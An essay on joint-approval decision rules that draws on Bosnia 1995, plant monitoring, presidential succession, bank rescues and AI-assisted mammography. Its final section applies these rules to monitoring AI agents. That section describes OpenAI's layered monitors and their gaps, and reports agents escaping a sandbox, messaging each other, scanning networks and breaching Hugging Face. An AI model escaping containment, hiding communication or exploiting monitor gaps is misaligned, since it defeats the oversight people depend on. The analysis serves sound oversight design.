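This difference in risk existed before anyone took a hostage. In *Responsibility of Command*, Bucknam (2003) found that commanders on both sides were under the greatest strain when they had to endanger their own forces without getting closer to completing their mission. The UN's generals were also army officers who doubted what air power could achieve, while NATO's senior airmen had more faith in it. The more reluctant party set the threshold for both, as in the case of the engineer who feared dismissal.

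The two organisations also wanted different things, so a faster dual-key procedure would only have exposed their disagreement sooner. In 1993, NATO wanted to use air power to help lift the siege of Sarajevo and to show its own resolve. The UN Secretariat welcomed the help but worried about retaliation against its staff. Boulden points out in *NATO and the United Nations During UNPROFOR* that NATO also brought a second layer of political decision-making, which made it harder for the UN to remain impartial.

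### The case for the UN key

The people who held the UN key had serious reasons for using it sparingly. Their soldiers were spread across Bosnia in small, lightly armed groups. Food, fuel and medicine reached the enclaves through Serb checkpoints, so the peacekeepers needed Serb cooperation even to supply themselves. The UN's successes could make its soldiers more vulnerable. After the Sarajevo agreement of February 1994, the UN sent several hundred soldiers into Serb-held territory to guard weapons the Serbs had put in storage, and critics warned that these soldiers could become hostages.

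On 8 July 1995, during the attack on Srebrenica, Janvier told the meeting in Geneva that the peacekeepers in the enclaves amounted to 900 potential hostages. NATO had bombed near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters, in late May, and the Serbs had responded by seizing UN personnel.

Akashi held that a peacekeeping force could not fight a war. On 7 July, he reported to New York that UNPROFOR could not defend the safe area and questioned the use of keeping troops where they could not even defend themselves. He told his staff that Boutros-Ghali had offered him the power to order air strikes on the morning of 11 July, and that he had declined it. Later that month, he objected to a NATO plan because he thought it made air strikes practically automatic.

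Memories of Somalia strengthened this caution. Eighteen American and 24 Pakistani soldiers had died there when peacekeeping turned into combat. In 2015, a speaker from the UN side said he and his colleagues had warned themselves against repeating that, and that some of them had perhaps learned the lesson too well.

Officials also needed to check the facts before bombing. On 10 July, an explosion drove a Dutch vehicle off the road. Its crew blamed a Bosniak hand grenade, but the explosion came from Serb fire. The battalion corrected its report that afternoon, but the Security Council had heard the wrong version, and the morning's discussion in Zagreb had focused on the Bosniaks' bad behaviour. A second look at the evidence would have been valuable, though here it would have strengthened the case for acting.

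These arguments are strongest against bombing on a given day while peacekeepers were within Serb reach. They are weaker as grounds for a lasting policy, because the Serbs could then prevent air attacks for as long as they could take hostages. Lieutenant General Rupert Smith, the British commander of UN forces in Bosnia, saw the same pattern of strikes, hostages and retreat. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that, unlike Janvier, he argued for firmer action to break it. That first required moving the peacekeepers out of danger, which the UN spent much of that summer doing.

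Boulden also suggests that the strain NATO put on impartiality may be a sign that impartiality was the wrong policy for Bosnia, rather than a sign of a fault in how the two organisations worked together.

### The key changes hands

Ministers from 15 countries met in London on 21 July, ten days after Srebrenica fell. They reached no formal consensus, and Russia objected to the conclusions, but the British chairman announced that an attack on Goražde, another safe area, would bring a "substantial and decisive response". An official at UN headquarters asked whether a single shell would count as an attack, or whether the Serbs would have to capture part of the enclave.

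The participants also disagreed about who now held the UN key. American officials said the meeting had given it to Rupert Smith and bypassed Boutros-Ghali, Akashi and Janvier. Boutros-Ghali's spokesman told reporters on 24 July that the Secretary-General still had it. The next day, NATO's council authorised air strikes to defend Goražde for as long as UN and NATO military commanders jointly thought necessary, including against troops massing nearby. On 1 August, the council extended this authorisation to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihać. Boutros-Ghali overruled Akashi's objection and delegated his authority to Janvier with immediate effect.

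An air strike still needed two keys, but two military commanders now held them. Neither had to ask a political superior before approving a strike, and their governments had said in advance which places they were to defend.

### 28 to 30 August

Shortly after 11 am on 28 August, a mortar round hit the same Sarajevo market as in 1994 and killed 37 people. Janvier was away on personal business, so the UN key had passed to Smith. UN investigators told Smith in a confidential report that the Serbs had fired the round, and he decided to use air strikes to drive Serb weapons out of range of the city.

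Smith did not turn his key at once, because a detachment of peacekeepers was still crossing Serb-held territory on its way out of Goražde. He telephoned the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, to make sure it could pass, and did not mention what the investigators had found. He was vague with the press too. The detachment crossed the border into Yugoslavia that evening, and at about 8 pm Smith turned his key. He consulted nobody above him at the UN, where officials learned of the decision six hours later. He spoke several times with his NATO counterpart, Admiral Leighton Smith, who agreed the conditions for strikes had been met. The bombing began at 3 am on 30 August.

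In August, forty hours passed between the mortar round and the first bombs, compared with seven hours between the first request of 11 July and the bombs at Srebrenica. The August delay did less damage because the Serbs were not about to capture Sarajevo, and Rupert Smith used part of it to get his soldiers out of reach.

The default also changed. According to United Nations records, the bombing would continue until both commanders judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended, so either commander, who could have blocked the bombing at the start, could now prolong it by withholding agreement. The commanders paused it on 1 September so that Janvier could meet Mladić, and resumed it together on 5 September when the Serbs had not withdrawn their weapons. Officials in New York disliked this open-ended commitment because they worried that it bound the UN to bombing until Mladić accepted terms he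 might refuse under fire.

The new key-holders deserve only part of the credit, because much else had changed since July. The last exposed peacekeepers had left eastern Bosnia, so the Serbs had lost most of their leverage over the UN. A new Rapid Reaction Force had heavy guns on Mount Igman and fired 600 rounds as the bombing began. The Serbs had threatened massive retaliation, but their response was fairly light: they shot down one French aircraft and fired a few rounds at UN positions.

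The Serbs were also losing the war elsewhere. On 4 August, Croatia had launched an offensive that destroyed the Serb republic on its territory within three days. The Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, had announced that he was dismissing Mladić. The United States had begun a peace initiative under Richard Holbrooke, who wanted a credible threat of air power behind it. UN officials had argued that a wider use of force would need a new Security Council mandate. After the bombing began, they argued that the existing mandate allowed it, and their briefing reflected what the United Nations report describes as a change of political will.

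The fate of Žepa, the safe area next to Srebrenica, suggests how much the will to use force mattered. Serb forces were already overrunning Žepa when Janvier received the key. UNPROFOR officers discussed threatening air strikes to save it, and the commander of their Sarajevo sector agreed this was worth trying. Janvier replied that the London meeting had made no commitment to use force for Žepa, and the officers dropped the plan.

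## Designs that keep the second check and avoid the stall

A deadline helps when a key-holder hesitates, but does little when one intends to refuse. On 10 July 1995, Janvier's headquarters considered a request for air support for more than three hours before he decided to wait. A thirty-minute deadline would have given the Dutch battalion an answer sooner, but the answer might well have been the same. Other remedies also address only some causes of a stall, and most create a new way to cheat.

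### Deadlines and what silence means

A deadline helps only if the rules state what happens when it passes. In the running example, suppose each monitor misses the deadline in 10% of cases, whether or not there is danger. Under joint approval, the rules could count silence as a refusal, so the plant keeps running. They could count it as an approval, which leaves the decision to the other monitor. Or they could shut the plant down whenever either monitor fails to answer.

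| A monitor's silence | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss, L = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts as refusal | 34.4% | 0.2% | 0.346C |
| counts as approval | 17.2% | 2.1% | 0.193C |
| shuts the plant | 15.4% | 19.2% | 0.344C |

Counting silence as approval does practically as well as having monitors who always answer (0.192C). An occasional absence does no harm because, at this ratio of L to C, one monitor alone does better than two keys. At L = 10C, counting silence as refusal is slightly better than counting it as approval (0.036C against 0.038C), and shutting the plant at every silence costs twice as much as never stopping it.

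A monitor may also stay silent on purpose. If silence means continue, a monitor that wants the plant to run can ignore the phone, which has the same effect as an open refusal but leaves no refusal to defend afterwards. A monitor that did this every time would raise the loss to 1.00C. If silence means stop, an inspector paid by a competitor can close a safe plant by not answering, at a loss of 0.99C.

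Counting silence as approval limits the damage to 0.150C, because if one monitor doesn't respond, the other decides alone. Anyone who wants to block a stop has to refuse openly. But a supervisor could shut the plant without the engineer's agreement by calling for a decision at three in the morning, when the engineer is unlikely to wake up in time.

The deadline must also be long enough for an honest monitor to look at the evidence and short enough to expire before the explosion, and meeting both requirements is not always possible. A monitor that prefers the default has no reason to answer early, so in contested cases the plant will often have to wait the full period.

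### Order, conditions and reasons

A *fixed order*, in which the engineer writes her assessment before the supervisor signs, breaks the deadlock in the manuals described earlier. It also helps against mutual waiting. If the engineer has to answer first, she knows that the supervisor will see her approval before he decides and will add his own if he also wants a stop. She also knows that nobody will ask why she approved first.

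The answers now come one after another, so judgements of two and ten minutes take twelve minutes instead of ten. The second monitor may also rely on the first's judgement, as could happen in the primed checks that nurses did in Sydney. A worse problem is that the first monitor can keep a case from reaching the second. Officers in Sarajevo did this on 6 July 1995, when they turned down a request for air support that Akashi never saw. The plant can prevent this by making the engineer forward the cases she refuses as well, though the second monitor then has many more cases to read.

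With *conditional approval*, a monitor's signature stays sealed and has no effect until the other monitor also signs. This removes the penalty for acting alone, which made each monitor wait for the other, so any chance that the other will sign is enough reason to sign. The American non-profit Callisto applied the idea to sexual assault by letting students store a report that would go to the university only if somebody else named the same attacker.

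If each monitor promises "I approve if the other approves", both keep their word when both approve, but also when neither does. The rules must therefore state that two conditional approvals together count as an actual one. They should also set an expiry time for approvals. Otherwise, the engineer might add her approval on Thursday to one that the supervisor gave based on Monday's reading. Sealed approvals take little effort to give, so some monitors will give them on weak evidence. And if the engineer finds out that the supervisor's approval is already in the envelope, she can shut down the plant alone whenever she chooses.

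A *duty to answer with reasons* helps resolve disagreements. If the supervisor writes "pressure rising since noon" and the engineer writes "that gauge failed its last test", they know what they disagree about and can check another gauge. The duty also makes it riskier to refuse for a bad reason, because someone may read the refusal later.

Writing out reasons takes time, so in an emergency the rules might require a monitor to answer at once and give its reasons the next day. A corrupt monitor can still invent good reasons. It can also stall indefinitely by asking for more information, which sounds responsible, so such requests should not extend the deadline for its answer.

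### A third key, or a person to call

Under a 2-of-3 rule, the monitors can decide even if two of them disagree or one doesn't answer. Suppose again that each monitor fails to answer in 10% of cases and that silence counts as refusal. The two-key rule then misses 34.4% of dangers, while the 2-of-3 rule misses 9.5%.

The plant can consult the third monitor only when the other two disagree, and the result will be the same as if all three had voted. When everyone answers, the first two disagree in about 960 of 10,000 cases. The extra delay is limited to those cases, where somebody has already seen an alarm.

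Whoever appoints the third monitor can settle most disagreements in advance by choosing someone known to tolerate leaks or to fear them. Drawing the third monitor at random from an agreed list makes this harder. Adding a third monitor may also change how the other two behave. A supervisor who dislikes signing shutdown orders can refuse, knowing that the third monitor will have to break the tie.

*Escalation* sends the case to a named person who can decide in the monitors' place or waive a rule. That can end a deadlock. A third vote may not, if the manuals still forbid each monitor to sign before the other. The named person usually knows less about the gauges than the monitors do, and may be unreachable. A list of deputies is a simple precaution. In August 1995, for example, the UN key passed to Rupert Smith because Janvier was away.

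Cases should go to a higher decision-maker automatically when the deadline passes, or when either monitor alone requests it, because a monitor that prefers the default will never ask for a decision. Who decides matters more than the procedure. A plant manager whose bonus depends on output has reason to overrule every shutdown, and anyone who wants the plant to keep running can lobby that manager. Adding levels also adds delay. In the summer of 1995, the UN instead moved its key down from political officials to commanders.

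### One key to pause, a review to decide

Pausing a plant for an hour is a much smaller step than shutting it down, so the two can have different rules. Suppose an alarm from either monitor pauses the plant, and a review then determines whether it shuts down or restarts. The pause costs 0.05C. The review is independent of both monitors and is wrong for 5% of dangerous plants and 5% of safe ones.

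A danger gets through if both monitors miss it or if the review wrongly releases the plant. A safe plant shuts down only if a monitor raises a false alarm and the review repeats the mistake:

misses: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595
false alarms: 0.0975 × 0.05 = 0.0049
share of cases paused: 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.0975 = 0.1064

At L = 100C, the expected loss per case is

0.0595C + 0.99 × 0.0049C + 0.1064 × 0.05C = 0.070C

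The loss is 0.107C under single approval and 0.192C under joint approval. At L = 10C, the loss is 0.016C under the pause design, again less than the 0.021C under joint approval. The pause design therefore has a lower loss than both simple rules on either side of their break-even point.

The pauses account for only 0.005C of the loss at L = 100C. Most of the rest, 0.050C, comes from the review releasing plants that are in danger. The plant can avoid much of this by shutting down without a review when both monitors raise an alarm. In those cases the odds of danger are 3.3 to 1, and a review that finds nothing lowers them to 1 to 5.8, still far above the 1 to 100 that justifies a stop. When only one monitor raises an alarm, the same result lowers the odds to about 1 to 1,000, and the plant should restart. If the review handles only these disagreements, the total loss falls to 0.031C.

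| Cost of a pause | Review after any alarm | Review only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.064C | 0.026C |
| 0.05C | 0.070C | 0.031C |
| 0.2C | 0.086C | 0.045C |
| 0.4C | 0.107C | 0.065C |
| C | 0.171C | 0.122C |

If every alarm triggers a review, the design loses its advantage over single approval once a pause costs about 0.4C. A refinery that needs a day to restart could easily reach that threshold, because an hour's pause there costs nearly as much as a shutdown.

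Pauses can also be dangerous. Suppose any interruption, whether a pause or a full stop, has a one in 100 chance of causing an accident as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. The loss is then 0.176C with a pause and review after any alarm, 0.203C under joint approval and 0.213C under single approval. If the chance is one in 50, joint approval is best, at 0.214C against 0.282C for the pause design, because it interrupts only 106 of 10,000 cases instead of 1,064. A second key therefore makes sense for an aircraft in flight, where interruptions carry this kind of risk. A pause may also fail to contain the danger. If one danger in ten struck during the pause, the loss would be 0.164C, and it would be better to shut the plant down fully at the first alarm.

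The review must add information the monitors did not have. Somebody can open a valve or fetch another instrument while the plant is safe. If the same two people only reread the same two gauges, and both must approve a full stop, the design works like joint approval with an added cost of 0.198C for the pauses.

A corrupt monitor does much less damage under this design. If it pauses every safe plant and stays silent in every danger, the loss is 0.24C, compared with more than 1.00C under either simple rule. The earlier proof showed that no rule can withstand one corrupt monitor without a third party, and an honest review fills that role. But a corrupt monitor could still keep the plant shut for ever by starting a new pause each time the review ends the last one, so a second pause should require new evidence.

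The review needs its own deadline and a default outcome if the reviewers fail to decide by then. People who want the plant to run will drag out the review if the pause lapses by default, and people who want it shut will do the same if the pause continues.

### A President who cannot serve

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1967, combines several of these devices. It covers a President who is unable to do the job and cannot or will not admit it. The intervention, a transfer of the President's powers to the Vice President, requires approval from the Vice President and a majority (at least eight) of the 15 executive department heads. Congress may by law name another body to act in place of the department heads.

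1. The Vice President and the majority send Congress a written declaration that the President is unable to serve. The Vice President takes over immediately as Acting President.
2. The President may write back that he is able. He then resumes his powers unless the Vice President and a majority repeat their declaration within four days.
3. If they do, Congress must decide within 21 days. If it is not in session, it has 48 hours to assemble first.
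4. Unless two-thirds of both Houses find that the President is unable to serve, he resumes his powers.

If no one declares the President unable to serve, he keeps his powers. After a first declaration, the Vice President stays in charge until the President objects. The President then gets his powers back after four days unless the Vice President and department heads renew the declaration. If they do, he gets them back after 21 days unless Congress votes to keep him out. Congress therefore can't keep a President out by postponing a vote, and if every senator votes, 34 votes in his favor are enough to restore him.

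A Vice President and eight department heads acting in bad faith could still keep a healthy President from power for up to 27 days, even if he objected at once. The text is not explicit about who governs during the first four days, but its drafters meant it to be the Vice President. For those weeks, the country and its armed forces might have a leader whose authority half the government disputed. That danger is a good reason to require more than one key to start the process.

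The drawback is that the opening step can stall. The President can dismiss department heads, so a secretary who sounds out colleagues and finds no support will probably lose the job. The Vice President can also block the step alone. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, the House of Representatives voted 223 to 205 to urge Mike Pence to act, but he declined. In 1981, after a gunman shot Ronald Reagan, aides prepared the necessary letters, but nobody signed them.

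Nobody has invoked Section 4, so its deadlines and defaults are untested. Presidents have handed over their powers for a few hours during medical procedures, but they did so voluntarily under Section 3.

### Three keys in one weekend

American financial regulators quickly used a joint-approval rule in March 2023. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank Failures* (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000, and it must normally resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Depositors with more than $250,000 may then lose money.

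The *systemic-risk exception* lets the FDIC protect uninsured depositors too. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024) lists the required approvals. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then determine that using the cheapest method to resolve the failed bank would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. On a full FDIC board of five, two members can block the recommendation.

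The Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve announced on Sunday 12 March that they would protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, later told Congress that the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards had both voted unanimously. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, places the key actions between 9 and 13 March.

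Three things probably helped. Everyone had the same deadline because banks and markets would open on Monday. If no one acted, depositors would lose money, and all three institutions feared that this might start runs on other banks. The law also fixed an order, with the boards recommending and the Secretary deciding, so officials knew who should go first. The UN and NATO had none of these advantages at Srebrenica.

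GAO concluded in January 2025 that the decision had likely prevented further instability, as ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2025) reports. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion in losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026).

The criticism is that approval came too easily. GAO reviewed the decision in *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) and warns in the summary that protecting all deposits can create moral hazard: banks and depositors take less care because they expect another rescue. That harm comes years later and falls on other people, whereas the key-holders would have had to answer for a panic on Monday. They had much the same reasons to approve, so their three approvals offered less protection against a false alarm than three independent judgments would have. Nobody can observe what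 would have happened without the guarantee, so an auditor can hardly give a firmer verdict than "likely."

A pause was hardly possible here. If the government had guaranteed deposits on Sunday and withdrawn the guarantee on Wednesday, it would probably have caused the run it was trying to prevent. The remaining check is to hold officials accountable afterwards. The law already required GAO to review the decision. A newer statute, described by the Congressional Research Service, widens that review and requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank. This may make officials more careful next time, though it cannot undo the moral hazard already created.

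### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening offers far better data, because programmes make the same decision thousands of times and later learn who had cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each scan separately. If either sees something suspicious, the scan goes to a discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. This is the pause design, where a radiologist's flag corresponds to the alarm and a recall to the full stop. The pause has little downside, since it takes some of the radiologists' time and usually only delays the woman's letter.

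Letting either reader flag a scan catches many cancers that would be missed if both had to flag it. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that in Norway, one of the two radiologists had passed the scan in 23% of the cancers that screening found. Some scans are still wrongly dismissed in the discussion. Women whose scans were dismissed there were more likely to have cancer later than women whose scans both readers had passed.

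Several programmes have tried replacing one of the two readers with an AI system. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI system each read the scans of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, without access to the others' decisions. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and could see the AI's markings. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women.

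| Readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

With one radiologist and AI, flags rose by 21%, but radiologists dismissed so many of them in discussion that recalls fell by 4%, while the number of cancers found rose by 4%. Adding a third reader found eight more cancers but required about a thousand more discussions. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the table understates the AI's performance. When only the AI had flagged a scan, the radiologists in the discussion knew that two colleagues had seen nothing, and may have been more inclined to dismiss the flag. The study also could not count cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

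A large British study shows how much readers can discard in discussion. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took past scans of 45,602 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader's opinion with the output of a Google AI system. Pairs of readers then held new discussions of the cases that required them. The women were followed for more than three years, so the 723 cancers included many that the original screening had not found.

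| | Two human readers | One human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after discussion | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women flagged by at least one reader | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Healthy women recalled after discussion | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The AI's lead shrank from almost ten percentage points to about one. In the discussions, the readers overruled it on 93 cancers it had flagged, 80 of which were found only after the original screening. But the readers sometimes had reason to distrust it. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's position, the AI had pointed to the wrong place. In 24, it had marked only the cancer.

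These discussions were less accurate than the plant's hypothetical review. They dismissed about 7% of the cancers that the original screening had found and the AI arm had flagged, close to the 5% assumed for the plant, but they upheld 27% of false flags. At those rates, the plant's loss would be about 0.11C, slightly more than under single approval. A needless recall is far less serious than a needless shutdown, though, because the woman only gets more tests.

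The two London centres also had different rules about when to hold a discussion. One held discussions only when the readers disagreed, and the AI raised their number by 142%. The other discussed every proposed recall, including those both readers wanted, and its discussions increased by 22% from a much higher starting point. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time across both centres would fall by 40%, assuming a discussion takes five times as long as a single reading. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the same replacement and found that reading time fell by 32%.

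An extra human review can be quick. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes screening in Aberdeen that kept both human readers and added an AI system after them. The AI flagged 1,345 of 10,889 scans that the readers had passed. A further human review recalled 55 of the women whose scans were flagged and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found in the usual way. Recalls rose by 11%. Nearly two-thirds of the extra reviews took half a minute or less.

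The most reliable evidence on missed cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with a different design. It assigned about 106,000 women, half to ordinary double reading and half to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two, and showed the radiologists its markings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds with AI and 1.76 with double reading, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and double reading caught 73.8%, with the same share of false alarms. Only one radiologist read the scans of many women in the AI group, so the trial does not test a rule under which either of two readers can flag a scan.

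The AITIC trial, also published in 2026, went further and let the AI clear low-risk scans, so no radiologist read the scans it failed to flag. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the scans. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, according to France's Institut national du cancer.

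*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in routine use in Germany, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and led to slightly fewer recalls. The comparison covered 463,094 women, who were not randomly assigned. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) warn that the larger and more precise gains come from studies of this kind, in which differences between the groups could account for the gains. They conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader or to sort scans, but not to replace the radiologist, and that each programme should test a system on its own patients before adopting it.

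## Joint approval in the monitoring of AI systems

An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by running commands and using other software, can do lasting damage while two monitors confer, whereas a discussion between two radiologists who disagree about a mammogram usually delays only the letter with the patient's results. But an agent is much easier to pause than a refinery or an aircraft, so the company running it can often act on one monitor's alarm without much disruption.

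### What a monitor can stop

The company can hold a single action, such as a command to delete files, until someone has checked it. It can pause the whole agent, or revoke its *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. It can halt a training run, in which the model learns from many attempts at tasks, or an evaluation run, which tests what the model can do. It can also withdraw the model from all use.

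| Intervention | Speed | How to undo it | Cost if mistaken | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | under a second | release the action | a short delay | single approval |
| Pause the agent | seconds | resume it, though open connections may drop | idle time | single approval, then a review with a deadline |
| Revoke its credentials | minutes | issue new ones | the task fails, and so does anything else that uses them | single approval, if no other system depends on them |
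| Halt a run | minutes to hours | restart from the last saved copy | lost computing time and a late project | single approval to halt, joint approval to restart |
| Withdraw a model | hours to days | restore it, though customers may have left | broken products and lost income | single approval to restrict access, 2-of-3 to withdraw |

Mistakes do more harm further down the table, so there is more reason to ask more people. Holding a harmless command wastes a few seconds, but withdrawing a harmless model hurts everyone who relies on it. If one person can restrict access immediately, three others have time to vote on withdrawing the model, and none of them can force or block the withdrawal alone.

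Even if a needless hold costs little, joint approval may be better for individual actions, because dangerous ones may be extremely rare. Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitors have the error rates of the running example. The break-even between joint and single approval then rises from about 52C to about 53,000C. If a needless hold costs ten cents of delay, single approval is still better whenever an unstopped danger would cost more than about $5,300, and losing a customer database could easily cost that. If a person must spend $5 worth of time on every hold, the break-even is about $264,000. Each monitor would also hold about 5,000 harmless actions for every dangerous one, so single approval works for individual actions only if software can clear most of the holds.

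Restarting a halted run is a risky act, so it suits two keys for the same reason that a missile launch does.

Some agents are dangerous to interrupt. Stopping one halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, and stopping one that is defending a network may let an attacker in. As with an aircraft in flight, requiring a second monitor's approval may then be worth the delay, unless the company can design the task with safe places to stop.

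### A chain of monitors

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents, including the Codex coding agents its staff use, with several layers of software before a person becomes involved.

Small classifiers called *activation probes* look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Another model then reads the agent's recent work, including its reasoning and tool use. If it detects a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test the evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that, for sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records to determine whether to alert a person.

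Each layer can drop a case that the previous one flagged, so an alert needs all of them to agree. This is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, and it misses some dangers at every step. OpenAI reduces these misses by setting the probes to catch as much as possible and accepting more false alarms, which is how thresholds should move under joint approval. Internal Codex traffic and training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go directly to the model reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

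The company also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. If the probes miss 10% of dangers, this sample recovers only one in 200 of all dangers. The sample is more useful for measurement, since it can show what the probes miss.

The reviewer checks Codex at the end of each turn and whenever Codex condenses its earlier work to free up space. Codex might therefore do a lot between checks during a long turn. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

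### Waiting for a person to confirm

Suppose an automated monitor raises an alarm about an agent that has two hours of work left. If the agent is dangerous, it does $20 of harm a minute. If it is safe, pausing it costs $1 a minute and stopping it for good wastes $500 of work. The person on call takes 20 minutes to reach a decision. She has the same error rates as the monitor and errs independently of it, so she dismisses 10% of real dangers and confirms 5% of false alarms.

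In the running example, 10,000 sessions produce 585 alarms, of which 90 are real and 495 false. If the agent keeps running until she confirms the danger, the losses are:

harm before she confirms: 81 × 20 × $20 = $32,400
dangers she dismisses: 9 × 120 × $20 = $21,600
safe sessions she stops: 24.75 × $500 = $12,375
total: $66,375

If the monitor pauses the agent while she looks, the first loss disappears, but idle time costs 495 × 20 × $1 = $9,900, bringing the total to $43,875. Letting the monitor permanently stop every flagged session would cost $247,500, which is more than the $216,000 of harm from ignoring every alarm.

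| Time until she answers | Agent runs meanwhile | Agent pauses meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $42,000 | $36,000 |
| 20 minutes | $66,000 | $44,000 |
| 60 minutes | $131,000 | $64,000 |
| she never answers | $216,000 | $248,000 |

If the reviewer eventually answers, pausing first is better whenever a dangerous agent does more than about $6 of harm a minute, no matter how long she takes. The last row assumes that a session nobody reviews is lost. If only one session in 10,000 were dangerous, almost every pause would interrupt a safe agent, and pausing first would be worthwhile only above about $617 of harm a minute.

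The delay before the alarm also adds to the cost. In September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. At $20 a minute, an 18-minute delay would cost $360 before anyone made a decision.

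OpenAI's most serious alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders can end the experiment. OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page.

This rule is much better than one that waits for proof of danger, because uncertainty leads to a pause. In the example, it would limit the harm from an unanswered alarm to $600 instead of $2,400. OpenAI does not say who decides if the three teams disagree. Half an hour is also far too long when a single command can do the harm, and the only useful intervention then is to hold that command before it runs.

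### A person who sees few true alarms

If one session in 10,000 is dangerous, only about one alarm in 560 is real. Someone who handles one alarm a day will see a real one about every eighteen months, and will be right to dismiss all the alarms in between.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If the person on call missed 30% of dangers instead of 10%, she and the monitor would miss 3% under single approval and 37% under joint approval, up from 19% in the running example.

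She may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output in place of one's own judgement. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had trained in using AI scored 85% on diagnostic cases when a language model's advice was sound and 73% when the advice for half the cases contained planted errors.

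These were medical tasks, so the size of the effect may be quite different for people who watch AI agents. The direction of the error also depends on what the software shows them. A responder who sees only the word "danger" may confirm every alarm, so her approval filters out nothing. If the alert comes with a summary that explains away the agent's behaviour, she may accept the explanation and dismiss a real danger. The nurses in Sydney had a similar problem when, before they checked, a colleague told them what they should find.

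Showing the responder the raw evidence before the machine's conclusion would help, as would staged alarms. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners used to finding weapons and shows who misses them. OpenAI already tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it could slip some of these into the responders' queue. A second language model holding the second key would answer within seconds at any hour, but it might make the same errors as the first, and some models waited far too long in the dining-philosophers tests.

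### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in a sandbox without direct internet access. They got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and went looking for material related to the test.

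OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It shows that staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| late May | reached the internet through Artifactory and left one another messages there | an internal team noticed an agent doing both |
| 27 June | scanned the internal network | responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
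| 4–5 July | overloaded Artifactory, having taken control of it | responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | reached the internet again, through the rebuilt server | |
| 11–13 July | broke into Hugging Face | |
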